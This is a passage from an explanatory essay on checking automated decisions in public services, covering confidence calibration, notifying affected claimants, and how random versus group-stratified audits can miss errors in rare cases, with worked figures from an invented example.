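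The participants were members of the public checking facts, and a wrong "true" counted the same as a wrong "false". A benefits office would have to weigh the two kinds of error differently. Its staff may also have evidence that nobody can find with a web search, so they may outperform the system on more cases than the participants did.

The greater danger is a system that reports high confidence in cases it often gets wrong. Suppose the new method in the invented example reports 95% confidence in every output. That is almost exactly right on average, since the method errs in 4.6% of cases. But unless reviewers are right more than 95% of the time, the rule automates every case, including the 100 unusual ones where the method is right only 40% of the time. A service should therefore measure calibration and V(x) separately for any group it has reason to worry about, or send that group's cases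 to people regardless of the reported confidence.

### Asking the person affected

The person affected often knows the missing fact. A claimant knows that the family flew home through Dublin, and a borrower knows which debt in the file belongs to someone else. Telling them about a decision before it takes effect makes them an additional check, and adds little work for the service when the output is right.

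The notice has to include enough detail to reveal a mistake. A claimant who is told "our records suggest you left the UK in March and did not return" can correct that specific claim if it is wrong, while one who is sent 73 general questions has to guess the problem. Somebody must also read the reply, which Equifax mostly failed to do when customers sent documents to dispute an entry.

The timing of a check matters at least as much. Under HMRC's 2026 process, an eligible family that replies in time loses nothing, though no published study has compared this process with the old one under otherwise equal conditions.

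Some people will not open the letter, or will be too ill or afraid to reply, so silence is weak evidence that a flag was right. People also complain mainly about errors that hurt them. They do not appeal against a benefit they should not have received, and a young child cannot object when a hotline decides not to send an investigator, so a service needs another way to find its false negatives.

### What a random audit can miss

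Auditors usually recheck a random sample. In the invented example, a sample of 500 from the 10,000 cases should contain about 23 errors, which is enough for a fair estimate of the overall error rate. But it should contain only five unusual cases, three of them wrong. Those three will not stand out among the 23 unless the auditors record the unusual feature and sort the errors by it. Even then, three errors in five cases would be consistent with a true error rate of anywhere from about 15% to 95% for unusual cases.

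Chance can hide the problem further. About one in five such audits would find at most one of the 60 misjudged unusual cases. If the group had only 20 members and 12 were misjudged, more than half of such audits would miss all 12.

Sampling by group solves this without extra work. The auditors could check 50 of the 100 unusual cases and 450 ordinary ones. They should find about 30 errors in the first group and 18 in the second, and they would know the error rate for unusual cases to within about ten percentage points. Simply adding up the errors would now give a misleading overall rate of 9.6%, because the sample contains far too many unusual cases. The auditors have to weight each group by its true share:

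0.99 × 4% + 0.01 × 60% = 4.56%

Auditors can sample a group separately only if someone has already identified it. HMRC could have drawn a separate sample from Northern Ireland, but it would first have had to realise that the border mattered. If the records don't include the unusual feature, auditors cannot sort by it.

Auditors can still look for features that the unusual cases share. These cases make up 13% of the errors in the random sample but only 1% of all cases, so a careful auditor who reads the 23 files with errors might notice what the three unusual ones have in common. Appeals and successful overrides are also worth reading for shared features, because in those cases someone has already found a reason to doubt the output.

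If the old method runs alongside the new one, an auditor can also read the cases where the two disagree. If each case has two possible answers, the error counts imply that the methods disagree on at least 40 of the 100 unusual cases, but on no more than 14% of the ordinary ones. Unusual cases therefore make up between 3% and 12% of all disagreements, and the auditor will come across them sooner than in a random sample. This will not reveal cases that both methods get wrong, such as those where both rely on the same incomplete record.
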